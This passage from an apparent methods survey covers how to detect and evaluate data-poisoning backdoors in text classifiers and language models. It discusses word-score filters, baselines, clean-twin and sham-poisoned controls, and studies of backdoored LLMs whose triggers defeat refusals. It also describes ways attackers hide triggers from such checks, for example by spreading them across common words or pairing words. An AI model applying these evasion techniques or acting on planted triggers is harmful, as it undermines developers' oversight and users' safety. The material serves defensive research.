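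The syntactic attack was harder to remove because it has no fixed wording. The word filter still caught most of it, probably because the paraphrases tend to begin with words like "when" and "if".

| Dataset, syntactic attack | Poison missed: words only | Poison missed: combined filter | Clean examples deleted: combined filter | Attack success: no filter | Attack success: combined filter | Attack success: clean twin |
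|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.2% | 0.5% | 26.5% | 95.9% | 29.7% | 16.9% |
| OLID | 1.2% | 1.2% | 24.1% | 99.9% | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| AG News | 25.9% | 7.2% | 32.1% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 4.1% |
| QNLI | 0.5% | 0.5% | 10.2% | 99.1% | 19.1% | 3.9% |

On AG News, the combined filter caught nearly 93% of the poison but made no practical difference. The attack had altered 21,600 articles, so a miss rate of 7.2% left about 1,550 of them in a filtered training set of 66,680, which is plenty to create a backdoor. On OLID, a model trained without any poison misclassified the paraphrases as often as the filtered model did, so the attack success of 59.3% is not evidence that the filter failed.

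The result also depends on which features the baseline scores. When He and colleagues scored pairs of adjacent words instead of single words, they still stopped the inserted-sentence attack, but the rare-string attack kept a 100% success rate on SST-2 and QNLI. That attack puts each string at a random position, so its neighbours keep changing and few pairs recur often enough to stand out.

### Testing suspicious words on the model

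A high score shows that a word predicts the label in the data, and a tester can then check whether the model responds to it. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, did this in two stages with FLAN-T5, a generative language model that they used as a sentiment classifier. They first ranked words by the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how common a word $w$ is in the suspected target class and in the others:

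$$\text{LLR}(w) = \log \frac{P(w \mid \text{target class})}{P(w \mid \text{other classes})}$$

In the second stage, they inserted each of the top-ranked words into training reviews from the other class and measured its attack success rate. For the main test, they had added the word "Seriously" to 5% of the positive reviews in SST-2 without changing any labels. These are five of the ten highest-ranked words:

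| Word | Uses in positive reviews | Uses in negative reviews | Log-likelihood ratio | Negative reviews turned positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seriously | 185 | 11 | 2.71 | 90.9% |
| powerful | 36 | 0 | 2.34 | 54.2% |
| portrait | 35 | 2 | 2.31 | 1.3% |
| solid | 33 | 0 | 2.25 | 39.6% |
| terrific | 26 | 2 | 2.01 | 47.0% |

"Powerful" and "portrait" have nearly the same ratio, but the model responds strongly to one and almost ignores the other. Counts from the training data could not have revealed this difference. The trigger, "seriously", also stands out less by ratio than it would by z-score. By the counts in the table, its z-score is around 12, compared with around 6 for "powerful", because the z-score rises with the number of examples and "seriously" has more.

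The first stage worked much worse when the attacker changed labels, because that attack needs far less poison. With about 17 relabelled reviews (a poison rate of 0.5%), the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time, but the trigger ranked only 639th. It ranked 149th at a rate of 1%. "Seriously" was more common in negative reviews before the attack, so a few relabelled reviews probably did little more than even out its counts. Raghuram and colleagues would test more words in the second stage, where they expect the real trigger to stand out.

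Attackers can use the z-score as well. *BITE* (Yan, Gupta and Ren, 2022) describes an attack that spreads its trigger over many ordinary words. At each step, a language model suggests natural ways to insert or substitute words in reviews that already have the target label. The attack picks the word that could reach the highest z-score through these edits, makes the edits, and repeats the process with another word. The resulting trigger words include "just", "really", "even" and "film". To use the backdoor, the attacker edits a new review to include as many of these words as fit naturally.

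Yan and colleagues' attack succeeded 62.8% of the time with 1% of SST-2 poisoned and every label correct, compared with 30.9% for the syntactic attack. They also tested a defence that deletes every word with a z-score above 3 from the training text. At a poison rate of 5%, it reduced their attack's success rate only from 66.2% to 56.7%. It reduced the syntactic attack's success rate from 49.9% to 33.9%.

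### Bag-of-words and format baselines

Word scores measure one feature at a time, but a classifier can combine hundreds of weak cues. To measure how well such cues together predict the labels, a tester trains a baseline, a model given the same labels but not the information needed to learn the concept. If the baseline does much better on held-out examples than always guessing the most common label, the labels are partly predictable without the concept.

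Baselines are better at finding shortcuts that appear throughout a dataset than at finding rare triggers. Suppose an attacker poisons 1% of a balanced two-class dataset. A baseline that detects the trigger perfectly but uses no other cue will be right on that 1% and on half of the rest, for an accuracy of about 50.5%. This is barely above chance, so the tester has to look at the few examples the baseline classifies with high confidence.

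A bag-of-words baseline receives the words in a text without their order, except for short phrases in some versions. It is usually a linear model with one weight per word. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used fake news dataset, gives two good reasons for choosing such a simple model. First, a tester can delete the words with the largest weights and see how much accuracy falls. Second, if a model this limited already scores near the top, a high score on the dataset is no evidence of sophisticated inference.

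This baseline can score almost as well as a larger model. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for Polish text, reports an average score across the categories of 0.911 out of 1 for a fine-tuned neural network and 0.868 for a bag-of-words model. On text from another source, both scores fell by about half, to 0.496 and 0.462. Vocabulary alone was therefore enough to achieve most of the network's score.

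For sentiment, though, a strong bag-of-words score is hard to interpret. A model can recognise "gripping" and "dull" by form, which makes them surface cues, but they also express the concept. Length and formatting are cleaner tests because they carry little meaning. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) trained a linear model on 27 such features, including sentence length, the rate of punctuation and the number of line breaks, with no access to the words. A smaller version used only line breaks, runs of spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes. Removing formatting differences lowered the 27-feature model's score by 0.20 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such differences often come from how the data was assembled, so a detector that relies on them may fail on text from other sources.

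These baselines can also help check an inspection tool. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a study of generative models, treats a probe as evidence about a model's internal information only if it beats two baselines trained on the same labels. One always guesses the most common label. The other predicts the label from word counts and simple properties of the prompt, such as its length or whether it mentions a year. The study reports the probe's advantage over the stronger baseline, because a probe that only matches the text baseline may be picking up the same surface cues.

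### Partial-input baselines

Another way to limit a model is to hide part of its input. For the digit images with a white square in one corner, a tester could train a baseline on that corner alone. The best-known examples come from natural language inference, where the task is to label how one sentence, the premise, bears on another, the hypothesis. The label is entailment if the premise implies the hypothesis, contradiction if it implies the hypothesis is false, and neutral if it implies neither. Since the label depends on both sentences, a model given only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing.

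Two groups showed that a model that sees only the hypothesis often does much better than guessing the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested this on ten datasets and beat guessing on six. On SNLI, their model scored 69%, compared with 34% for guessing. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, scored 67% on SNLI with a model that used only the hypothesis's words and adjacent word pairs.

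The cues came from the way people wrote the data. Paid workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. They often used "nobody" or "no" to contradict the premise, and they added a detail to write a neutral hypothesis, one that was merely possible. The added details made neutral hypotheses longer, and half of the hypotheses with at least twelve words were neutral. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test set by whether their baseline had answered correctly. Three leading models of the time scored 92% to 93% on the examples the baseline got right, but only 69% to 73% on those it got wrong.

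Replacing the workers with language models doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the test on datasets whose hypotheses came from language models, and hypothesis-only classifiers again did well. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses worked better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that the language models produce some of the same cues.

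### Shuffled labels

To find out how far above chance a baseline has to score, a tester can randomly shuffle the labels among the training examples, retrain the baseline, and repeat this perhaps a hundred times. Shuffling keeps the texts and the number of examples in each class but breaks the link between text and label. The scores on held-out examples then show how much a baseline's accuracy varies by luck. Training accuracy is no use here because a large model can memorise random labels.

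Shuffling can also expose mistakes in the test. Suppose the tester chose the baseline's vocabulary by taking the words with the highest z-scores in the full dataset, including the test examples. Information about the test labels has then leaked into the baseline, so the baseline will still beat chance when the tester shuffles all the labels.

The same procedure gives a threshold for the z-scores themselves. After each shuffle, the tester records the largest score of any word. The level that this maximum exceeds in only 5% of shuffles can replace the calculated threshold of 4.8, and it is more reliable for rare words, for which the formula is only approximate. But shuffling destroys the links to the concept along with the links to surface cues. Beating the shuffled version therefore proves that the baseline has found some real pattern, which may or may not be a shortcut. (Control tasks for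 probes use arbitrary labels for a related purpose.)

### Predicting the source of an example

Developers often build a training set by combining several smaller ones. If some of these contain only one label, a model can learn to recognise an example's source and infer the label from it. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, studied this in classifiers that detect malicious prompts from the activations of generative language models. The data consisted of about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, several of them entirely malicious or entirely harmless. A simple classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy.

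The usual test doesn't reveal this problem because the training and test examples come from the same sources. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the tester trains the classifier on all the datasets except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin compared the two methods by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. For the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B, AUC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

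The averages hid large differences between datasets. When a dataset was held out of training, accuracy on it fell from 94.5% to 69.1% in one case, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% in another. A held-out dataset may contain a kind of attack that the others lack, so some of the drop could reflect a harder task rather than the loss of a shortcut. Attack type is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the same method scored 90.8% on one dataset of plainly harmful requests and 42.8% on another.

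To see which features depended on particular datasets, Fomin compared the weights of the classifiers. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, of which only a few are active at once. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ when the classifier trains on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is missing. The feature's coefficient retention is

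$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A value near 1 means that the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. A value near 0 means that the weight comes from a single dataset, and a negative value means that the weight changes sign. With a cut-off of 0.5, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features in Llama-3.1-8B (28%) were shortcuts, but the share ranged from 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 were much more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so checking only that difference would not have exposed them. One of these six kept just 3% of its weight when one dataset was left out.

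Removing all 14 shortcut features lowered AUC by only 0.1 points because other features made up for them, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the drop in performance. Seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets extra weight, also failed to close the gap.

Leaving out one dataset at a time could help detect poisoning when all the poison comes from one source. A classifier trained without that source would not have the backdoor, and the trigger's coefficient retention would be close to zero. If the attacker had spread the poison over several sources, the classifier would still have the backdoor whichever dataset was left out.

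### What strong and weak baselines imply

A strong baseline shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a full model trained on the same data uses it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether full models do in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They selected inference examples that a hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words model had answered correctly, then rewrote the premise so that the right label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. In one original premise, a girl walks an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert. In the rewritten premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which makes the same hypothesis true.

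A model that ignored the premise would keep giving the old answer and get every edited example wrong. On the 300 edited SNLI examples, the full model was right 76% to 90% of the time for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% of the time for the sixth, from neutral to entailment. It did about as well on 300 examples from a related task, scoring 75% to 76%. A bag-of-words model that received both sentences scored 16% and 24% on the two sets. Only changes to the full model's inputs could have shown that it still used the premise most of the time after training on data full of shortcuts. The 42% suggests that some of the hypothesis cues still affected its answers.

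Weak baselines are just as easy to overinterpret. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) added a code word to each premise and hypothesis in SNLI. If the premise contained A, then B in the hypothesis meant entailment, F meant contradiction and D meant neutral. The other code words followed the same scheme, so each one appeared equally often with every label. A model that reads both sentences can therefore get every label right from the code words alone, while a model that reads only one learns nothing from its code word.

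Real data contains cues of this kind. Feng and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only model that scored 70.1% on SNLI. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples that had seemed to require the full premise. Given the noun "camera", the model correctly judged "The young boy is crying" to be a contradiction, probably because children near cameras in the training data tend to smile. *UNMASK* (2026) searches for patterns that can span both sentences. When the premise contained "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contained "never" or "no", the odds of a contradiction were ten times higher than otherwise, though only 1% of examples fit the pattern.

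An attacker can hide a trigger from single-word scores in the same way. Suppose 100 poisoned reviews contain the same two words and are labeled "negative". The attacker also adds 100 positive reviews with only the first word and 100 with only the second. If neither word appears elsewhere, each occurs in 100 negative and 100 positive reviews and has a z-score of zero, while the pair has a z-score of 10. Scoring every pair from a vocabulary of 30,000 words would require about 450 million comparisons, but this would raise the threshold to only about 6.5, and the pair would still exceed it.

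Counting pairs won't reliably find a semantic trigger, such as praise of a male actor in any wording, because each phrase may occur only a few times. The z-score formula still works if people read the reviews and mark the ones that contain such praise, but they have to suspect that trigger first.

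## Comparison models that isolate the effect of poisoning

To find out what the poison did to a classifier, a tester can train comparison models that each differ from it in one respect. Suppose an attacker adds "He is a strong actor" to 500 IMDb reviews and labels them negative, and the trained classifier then calls 96% of positive reviews negative when they contain the sentence. The classifier may have learned the sentence as a backdoor trigger. But the sentence might also confuse any sentiment classifier, or the 500 wrong labels might have made this one lean towards "negative" whatever the review contains.

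| Model | What is held fixed | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | Training method and clean data | The trigger has the same effect on a model that nobody poisoned |
| Sham-poisoned model: same pattern, no link to the label | Pattern and number of examples that contain it | Seeing the pattern in training is enough, whatever the labels |
| Same wrong labels, no pattern | Number and direction of label changes | The wrong labels alone push the model towards the attacker's label |
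| Model poisoned with a different trigger | Poison rate and label changes | The result depends on one particular trigger, or any insertion would work |
| Series of poison rates | Trigger and training method | The result holds only at one rate, or doesn't depend on the poison at all |
| Repeated runs with different random seeds | Everything except the seed | The result is a lucky or unlucky run |

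All of these comparison models require control over training, so they mostly suit researchers who planted the poison themselves. A developer who suspects some examples can train a model without them, but it will be a clean twin only if the suspicion is right.

### The clean twin

To use a clean twin, the tester adds the trigger to the same test inputs for both models and compares how often each returns the attacker's label. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, did this for several attacks on text classifiers. One inserts a fixed trigger, another is the syntactic paraphrasing attack, and a third rewrites the text in a style such as poetry. These are some of their results for BERT:

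| Attack and dataset | Attack success: clean twin | Attack success: poisoned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger, SST-2 | 8.9% | 100% | 91.1 points |
| Syntactic, SST-2 | 25.5% | 98.2% | 72.7 points |
| Poetry style, SST-2 | 79.5% | 93.4% | 13.9 points |
| Poetry style, hate speech | 88.6% | 90.0% | 1.5 points |

On the hate speech data, rewriting the text as poetry fooled the clean model almost as often as the poisoned one. Shen and colleagues found two reasons for such high rates. Rewriting can produce text unlike the training data, which they detected in 21.1% of the SST-2 poetry examples, and it can change the meaning so that the attacker's label becomes correct.

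They propose reporting the difference between the two success rates:

$$\text{ASRD} = \big|\,\text{ASR}(f_p, T_p) - \text{ASR}(f_c, T_p)\,\big|$$

Here $f_p$ is the poisoned model, $f_c$ its clean twin and $T_p$ the set of test inputs with the trigger. The difference is informative, but the clean twin's failure rate limits how large it can be. If the clean twin already fails on 79.5% of inputs, poisoning can add at most 20.5 points. On SST-2, the poetry attack added 13.9 of those 20.5 points, or about 68%, so it was stronger than it appears from the difference alone. On the hate speech data, it added only 13% of the maximum possible increase. It is also better to drop the absolute value, which hides cases where the poisoned model responds less than its twin.

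A tester can't use the clean rate from another study. With the syntactic attack on OLID, the clean BERT model that Shen and colleagues trained returned the attacker's label 3.8% of the time, while the clean model in the filtering study by He, Xu and colleagues did so 59% of the time. A different target label or different paraphrases could produce this gap.

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) uses another correction, counting a success only if the model classified the input correctly before the trigger was added. This matters for weak classifiers. The least accurate model that Yavuz and Gursoy attacked got about a third of ordinary test reviews wrong before any poisoning, and their success rate doesn't exclude such errors. Even with this correction, a clean twin is still needed, because the trigger might change a clean model's correct answers too.

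A trigger can also hurt a model's performance without producing the attacker's outcome. *When the World Lies* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, added the attacker's patch to the inputs of clean models. On one task, Reacher, success fell from 81% to 52%, but the model's actions did not tend towards the one the attacker wanted. Counting every failure as a successful attack would have attributed to the backdoor harm that the patch causes by itself.

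If the developer starts from a model that someone else trained, it is also useful to compare the poisoned model with that original. Raghuram and colleagues compared the original FLAN-T5 with versions fine-tuned with and without poison. Comparing the poisoned version with the original shows what fine-tuning changed, and comparing it with the clean version shows how much of that change depended on the poison.

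### Separating the pattern from the labels

An attack that changes labels adds both a pattern and wrong labels to the data. A clean twin is trained on data with neither, so two more models are needed to separate the pattern's effect from that of the wrong labels.

To train a sham-poisoned model, the tester adds "He is a strong actor" to 500 reviews but keeps their correct labels, choosing positive and negative reviews in the same proportions as in the whole dataset. The sentence then appears as often in this model's training data as in the poisoned model's, but it doesn't predict the label. To train a model with wrong labels and no pattern, the tester changes the labels of the same reviews that the attacker used and leaves their text alone. The digit network trained by Clarke and colleagues shows why this second comparison is useful, because it classified most low digits as "7" even without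 the trigger. Clean-label attacks have no wrong labels, so testing them requires only the sham-poisoned model.

With the clean twin and the poisoned model, this makes four models, one for each combination of pattern and labels. Suppose that the share of triggered positive reviews classified as negative is 96% for the poisoned model, 12% with wrong labels only, 6% with the pattern only, and 8% for the clean twin. The effect of linking the pattern to the wrong label is then

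$$(96 - 12) - (6 - 8) = 86 \text{ points}$$

The first bracket is the pattern's effect when the labels are wrong, and the second is its effect when they are right. In this invented example, the second is slightly negative because the sham-poisoned model has learned to ignore the sentence.

Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to put decoys into the poisoned model's own training data. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small language models to answer questions about capital cities. The models learned to agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested after a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:". Khilar also added decoy prefixes that shared some of the trigger's wording and appeared equally often, but were followed by correct answers. A tool that only detects that some prefix was special in training will pick a decoy as readily as the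 trigger, so decoys help test whether an inspection tool is relying on surface cues. But they also change what the model learns, because it has to distinguish the trigger from similar phrases.

### Changing the trigger

A result from one trigger may not hold for another. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) poisoned 5% of the training data for a language model that acts as an agent. The attack succeeded 98.2% of the time with a semantic trigger, but 8.4% of the time with a string of 100 random tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads). By contrast, *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) replaced its trigger word, "dormant", with "innate" and then with "recessive", and the attack remained about as effective on four language models.

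The tester can also try each poisoned model on the other model's trigger. If a classifier poisoned with "He is a strong actor" responds equally to the other model's trigger sentence, the poison may have made it sensitive to insertions in general. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, found several effective alternative triggers for poisoned image classifiers without using the original trigger or the training data. They concluded that poisoning makes a classifier vulnerable to anyone with access to it. But Tao and colleagues later found natural backdoors in every clean model they tested, so the tester can only measure how much of this weakness the poison added by comparing the classifier with an otherwise identical model trained without the poison.

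Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, made ten variants of each trigger in backdoored language models by splitting it into syllables or groups of characters. The variants also produced harmful answers. They may have worked because they resembled the trigger or because almost any odd word would have worked, and the success rate of unrelated words would help to tell these apart. (Synonyms and paraphrases test a different matter, whether the backdoor follows meaning.)

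### Varying the poison rate

If the poison causes the behaviour, the effect should normally grow with the number of poisoned examples and be absent from a model trained without any. A natural backdoor would be present even in that model. Training models at several poisoning rates also shows where the effect levels off. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of language models, attack success stopped rising beyond about 50 poisoned examples. Above that point, two triggers can both have success rates near 100% even if one needs far less poison than the other, so comparisons between triggers should include poisoning rates at which the attack only partly works.

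The range of poison rates matters as much as the number of rates tested. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020) used six rates for digit classifiers, from 5% to 50%. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) used 1%, 5% and 10%. Both sets of rates are too high to locate the threshold of an attack that already works with a few dozen poisoned examples in a large dataset.

### Repeated runs

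A random seed usually determines a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples, and it may also determine which examples the researcher poisons. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) criticised earlier experiments for sometimes using only one set of starting parameters or attacking only one target image. Each of its own trials used one of ten trained copies of a network, chosen at random, and randomly chosen images.

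Papers still differ in how many training runs they use. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* used one fixed seed throughout, which lets others repeat the experiment exactly but can't show how much the results would change with another seed. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* used five seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation, and *The TrojAI Software Framework* trained 15 models for each of 144 configurations. How many runs a conclusion needs depends on the size of the effect, which a later section covers.

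The clean twin also needs to be trained more than once. Khilar measured how strongly fine-tuning had changed the way a model's weights act on each token, hoping that the trigger's tokens would stand out. But the scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model correlated at 0.78. Most of the pattern came from the original model, so a high score alone was weak evidence that a token belonged to the trigger.

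Khilar therefore compared clean models with one another. Five clean models make ten pairs, which give a mean $\mu(k)$ and a standard deviation $s(k)$ for the score of each token $k$. The suspect model's score $\sigma(k)$ then becomes

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Estimating $s(k)$, the ordinary variation between clean models, requires more than one clean twin. The method recovered no triggers until it accounted for this variation, after which the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase in all 14 backdoors whose attacker did not try to evade the method. The same calculation works for other measurements, including a classifier's response to an inserted sentence.

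### Backdoor learning curves

Changing the poison rate means changing the dataset. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, keep the dataset fixed and gradually increase the weight that training gives to the poisoned examples. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how far a model's outputs are from the labels. With clean examples $D$, poisoned examples $P$ and parameters $w$, they solve

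$$w^\star(\beta) \in \arg\min_w \; L(D, w) + \beta\, L(P, w) + \lambda\, \Omega(w)$$

The weight $\beta$ ranges from 0 to 1. At 0 the poisoned examples have no influence, so the result is a clean twin, and at 1 they count in full. The last term is regularisation, which penalises complex rules (often through large parameters), and a higher $\lambda$ strengthens the penalty.

The backdoor learning curve shows the loss on triggered test inputs, scored against the attacker's label, as $\beta$ rises. If the curve drops steeply near 0, even a little weight on the poison is enough to teach the backdoor. The backdoor learning slope measures this initial drop:

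$$\theta = -\frac{2}{\pi} \arctan\left( \frac{\partial L(P_{\text{test}}, w^\star(\beta))}{\partial \beta} \bigg|_{\beta = 0} \right)$$

The arctangent and the factor in front of it keep the slope between −1 and 1, and the minus sign makes it positive when the loss falls. A value near 0 means the classifier barely begins to learn the backdoor. For simple classifiers, influence functions let us calculate the slope from the clean model alone, by estimating how a small change in a training example's weight would affect the loss on a test example.

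Khaddaj and colleagues' measure of feature strength is similar, but it can fall to zero when the data already contain many poisoned examples. The slope avoids this problem because it starts from the clean model, but to use it the tester has to know which examples are poisoned.

Cinà and colleagues tested linear classifiers and support vector machines, which can draw nonlinear boundaries, on pairs of image classes such as aeroplanes and frogs. Weaker regularisation, more poisoned examples, and a larger or more visible trigger each made the curves steeper. The loss on clean images hardly changed if the classifier was flexible enough.

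The most useful finding is that some strongly regularised classifiers had high clean accuracy but hardly learned the backdoor. A linear classifier needs large weights on the pixels the trigger covers to respond to it, and regularisation penalises large weights. More flexible classifiers could learn the trigger without becoming noticeably more complex. The range of regularisation settings that kept the backdoor out also shrank as the trigger became larger or more visible, so regularisation does not guarantee protection against a stronger attack.

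Comparison models must match in regularisation and training time. Cinà and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, with 5% poison. The attack succeeded on 41.6% of triggered images after ten passes through the data and on 52.6% after fifty. A tester who compared two triggers but trained one network for longer could mistake the effect of the extra training for a property of the trigger.

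The slope was less informative for deep networks. Because influence functions are unstable for these networks, Cinà and colleagues trained them with a small weight $h$ on the poison and divided the change in loss by $h$. With $h = 0.01$ and ten passes, ResNet-18 had a slope of 0.9955 at both 5% and 15% poison, but attack success rose from 41.6% to 88.0%. The slope indicated that the network begins to learn the backdoor quickly, but it didn't predict how well the finished attack would work.

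### Backdoored language models beside clean ones

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these comparisons to about 800 backdoored generative language models, made from six original models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some backdoors stopped a model from refusing harmful requests, while others made its answers negative or made it label dangerous requests as safe. Hughes and colleagues also fine-tuned a clean twin for each configuration.

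They first compared the models on four standard tests of general ability. The backdoored models' average scores stayed within about 2.5 points of the clean fine-tunes'. But in a post about the same benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues reported shifts of −7.5 to +10 points on one of those tests, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Backdoors against refusal lowered the score, while those that made answers negative raised it.

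Comparing the poisoned models with the original models would have mixed these shifts with the ordinary effects of fine-tuning. Averaging across models would have hidden them, since a fall in one model can cancel a rise in another. But each configuration has only one clean model, so we don't know how much two clean fine-tunes would differ on TruthfulQA, which makes the smaller shifts hard to interpret.

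Hughes and colleagues then looked for the planted triggers. They ranked each trigger against thousands of random tokens from the model's vocabulary by inserting each one separately into held-out prompts and measuring attack success. The post reports 12,000 random tokens, while *ToxScreen* reports about 24,000. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 model-attack combinations and in the top three in 17.

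The random tokens often worked too. In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the planted trigger overcame refusals 97% of the time, and the median for the other tokens was 53%. In a version of Qwen3-4B trained to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed "unsafe" to "safe", so the trigger's first-place rank meant very little. In another version of Qwen3-4B, with a backdoor against refusal, the trigger ranked only 345th. That is within the top 2% of candidates, but anyone searching for it would find 344 more effective tokens first.

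A trigger's success rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate for arbitrary insertions. In the film review example, a tester could insert a few hundred unrelated sentences about as long as "He is a strong actor". If most of them also made the classifier label positive reviews as negative, the planted sentence's 96% success rate would be weak evidence that the classifier had learned that particular sentence. For an image classifier, the tester could use random patches of the same size as the trigger, placed in the same corner.

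Hughes and colleagues treat the other successful tokens as jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what it would normally refuse. Another possible explanation is that the model may have learned to respond to any added token, not just the planted one. For a single-token trigger, their training data paired each prompt containing the token with the same prompt without it, so the presence of any extra token predicted the attacker's behaviour as well as the planted token did. Adding decoy tokens with normal answers to the training data, as Khilar did with prefixes, would test this explanation.

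### Which controls published studies include

Clean baselines and several poison rates are fairly common, but they don't always serve the same purpose. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* trained a clean baseline for every dataset and model type, then retrained at poison rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. *The Model Plants the Trigger* used clean baselines to check that general ability had not declined. Such checks show damage to ordinary performance, but measuring how much of the attack's success depends on the poison requires testing the clean model on inputs with the trigger, as Shen and colleagues did.

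Hughes and colleagues compared their benchmark with five earlier benchmarks of poisoned language models and found that only two varied the poison rate and none varied the trigger's position. Full sham-poisoned models seem to be even rarer. Khilar's decoys come close, as do the squares that Clarke and colleagues put in the opposite corner of correctly labelled digits. In both cases, though, the decoys were in the same training set as the real trigger.

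Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that the papers often reported too little about how a defence behaves when there has been no attack. Without that information, a developer can't tell how often the defence would raise a false alarm or damage a clean model. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, where training extra comparison models takes relatively little compute.

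## Testing whether the classifier still uses the intended concept

A tester who has only the finished classifier can't train a second one on clean data for comparison, but can still vary the inputs to separate features that normally occur together. Pfungst did this with the horse Clever Hans by letting him see some questioners and not others.

### Varying the concept and the cue separately

In a two-by-two design, the concept takes one of two values and the cue is either present or absent, which gives four kinds of input. For a poisoned sentiment classifier, the concept is the review's sentiment and the cue is the trigger sentence, "He is a strong actor". Suppose the classifier labels these shares of reviews "negative":

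| | Without the trigger | With the trigger | Effect of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 4% | 97% | 93 points |
| Negative reviews | 95% | 99% | 4 points |
| Effect of sentiment | 91 points | 2 points | |

The concept effect is the change in output when only the concept changes, and the cue effect is the change when only the cue changes. Write $N_{s,t}$ for the share labelled "negative", where $s$ is the sentiment ($+$ or $-$) and $t$ is 1 with the trigger and 0 without it. Then

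$$\text{concept effect} = N_{-,t} - N_{+,t}, \qquad \text{cue effect} = N_{s,1} - N_{s,0}$$

$$\text{interaction} = (N_{-,1} - N_{+,1}) - (N_{-,0} - N_{+,0}) = 2 - 91 = -89 \text{ points}$$

The interaction is the amount by which the trigger changes the effect of sentiment. It would be zero if the two effects were additive. Here, sentiment moves the output by 91 points in ordinary reviews and by 2 points in reviews with the trigger, so the classifier has learned sentiment and the trigger overrides it. The classifier would appear to give the two about equal weight in every review if we looked only at their average effects, which are 46.5 points for sentiment and 48.5 for the trigger.

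Percentages close to 100 leave little room for change, so part of the interaction could come from using a percentage scale. Odds don't have this ceiling. Going from a positive to a negative review multiplies the odds of a "negative" label by 456 without the trigger, but only by about 3 with it. Sentiment still has some influence on triggered reviews, but far less than on ordinary ones.

The 91 points are evidence about sentiment only if the positive and negative reviews are alike in other respects. If the negative reviews are also longer, a classifier that measures length could produce the same results. Testers therefore try to build inputs that differ only in the concept or only in the cue.

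### Conflicting cues

A positive review with the trigger is a conflict input, because the sentiment points to one label and the trigger to the other. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known conflict test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the texture of another, to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and showed them to people and to networks trained on ImageNet.

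Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while the answers of ResNet-50, a standard image network, matched the texture 77.9% of the time. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same architecture on images whose textures came from random paintings, its share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%, so the training data accounted for much of the difference. These percentages leave out the many answers that matched neither cue. For a classifier with more than two labels, a tester should report the share of "neither" answers too.

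In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that a conflict test measures which cue a classifier follows, and it may follow a cue because that cue is more prominent. In the 2018 images, the texture filled the background as well as the object, and included colours and pieces of outline. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% after the same shuffling.

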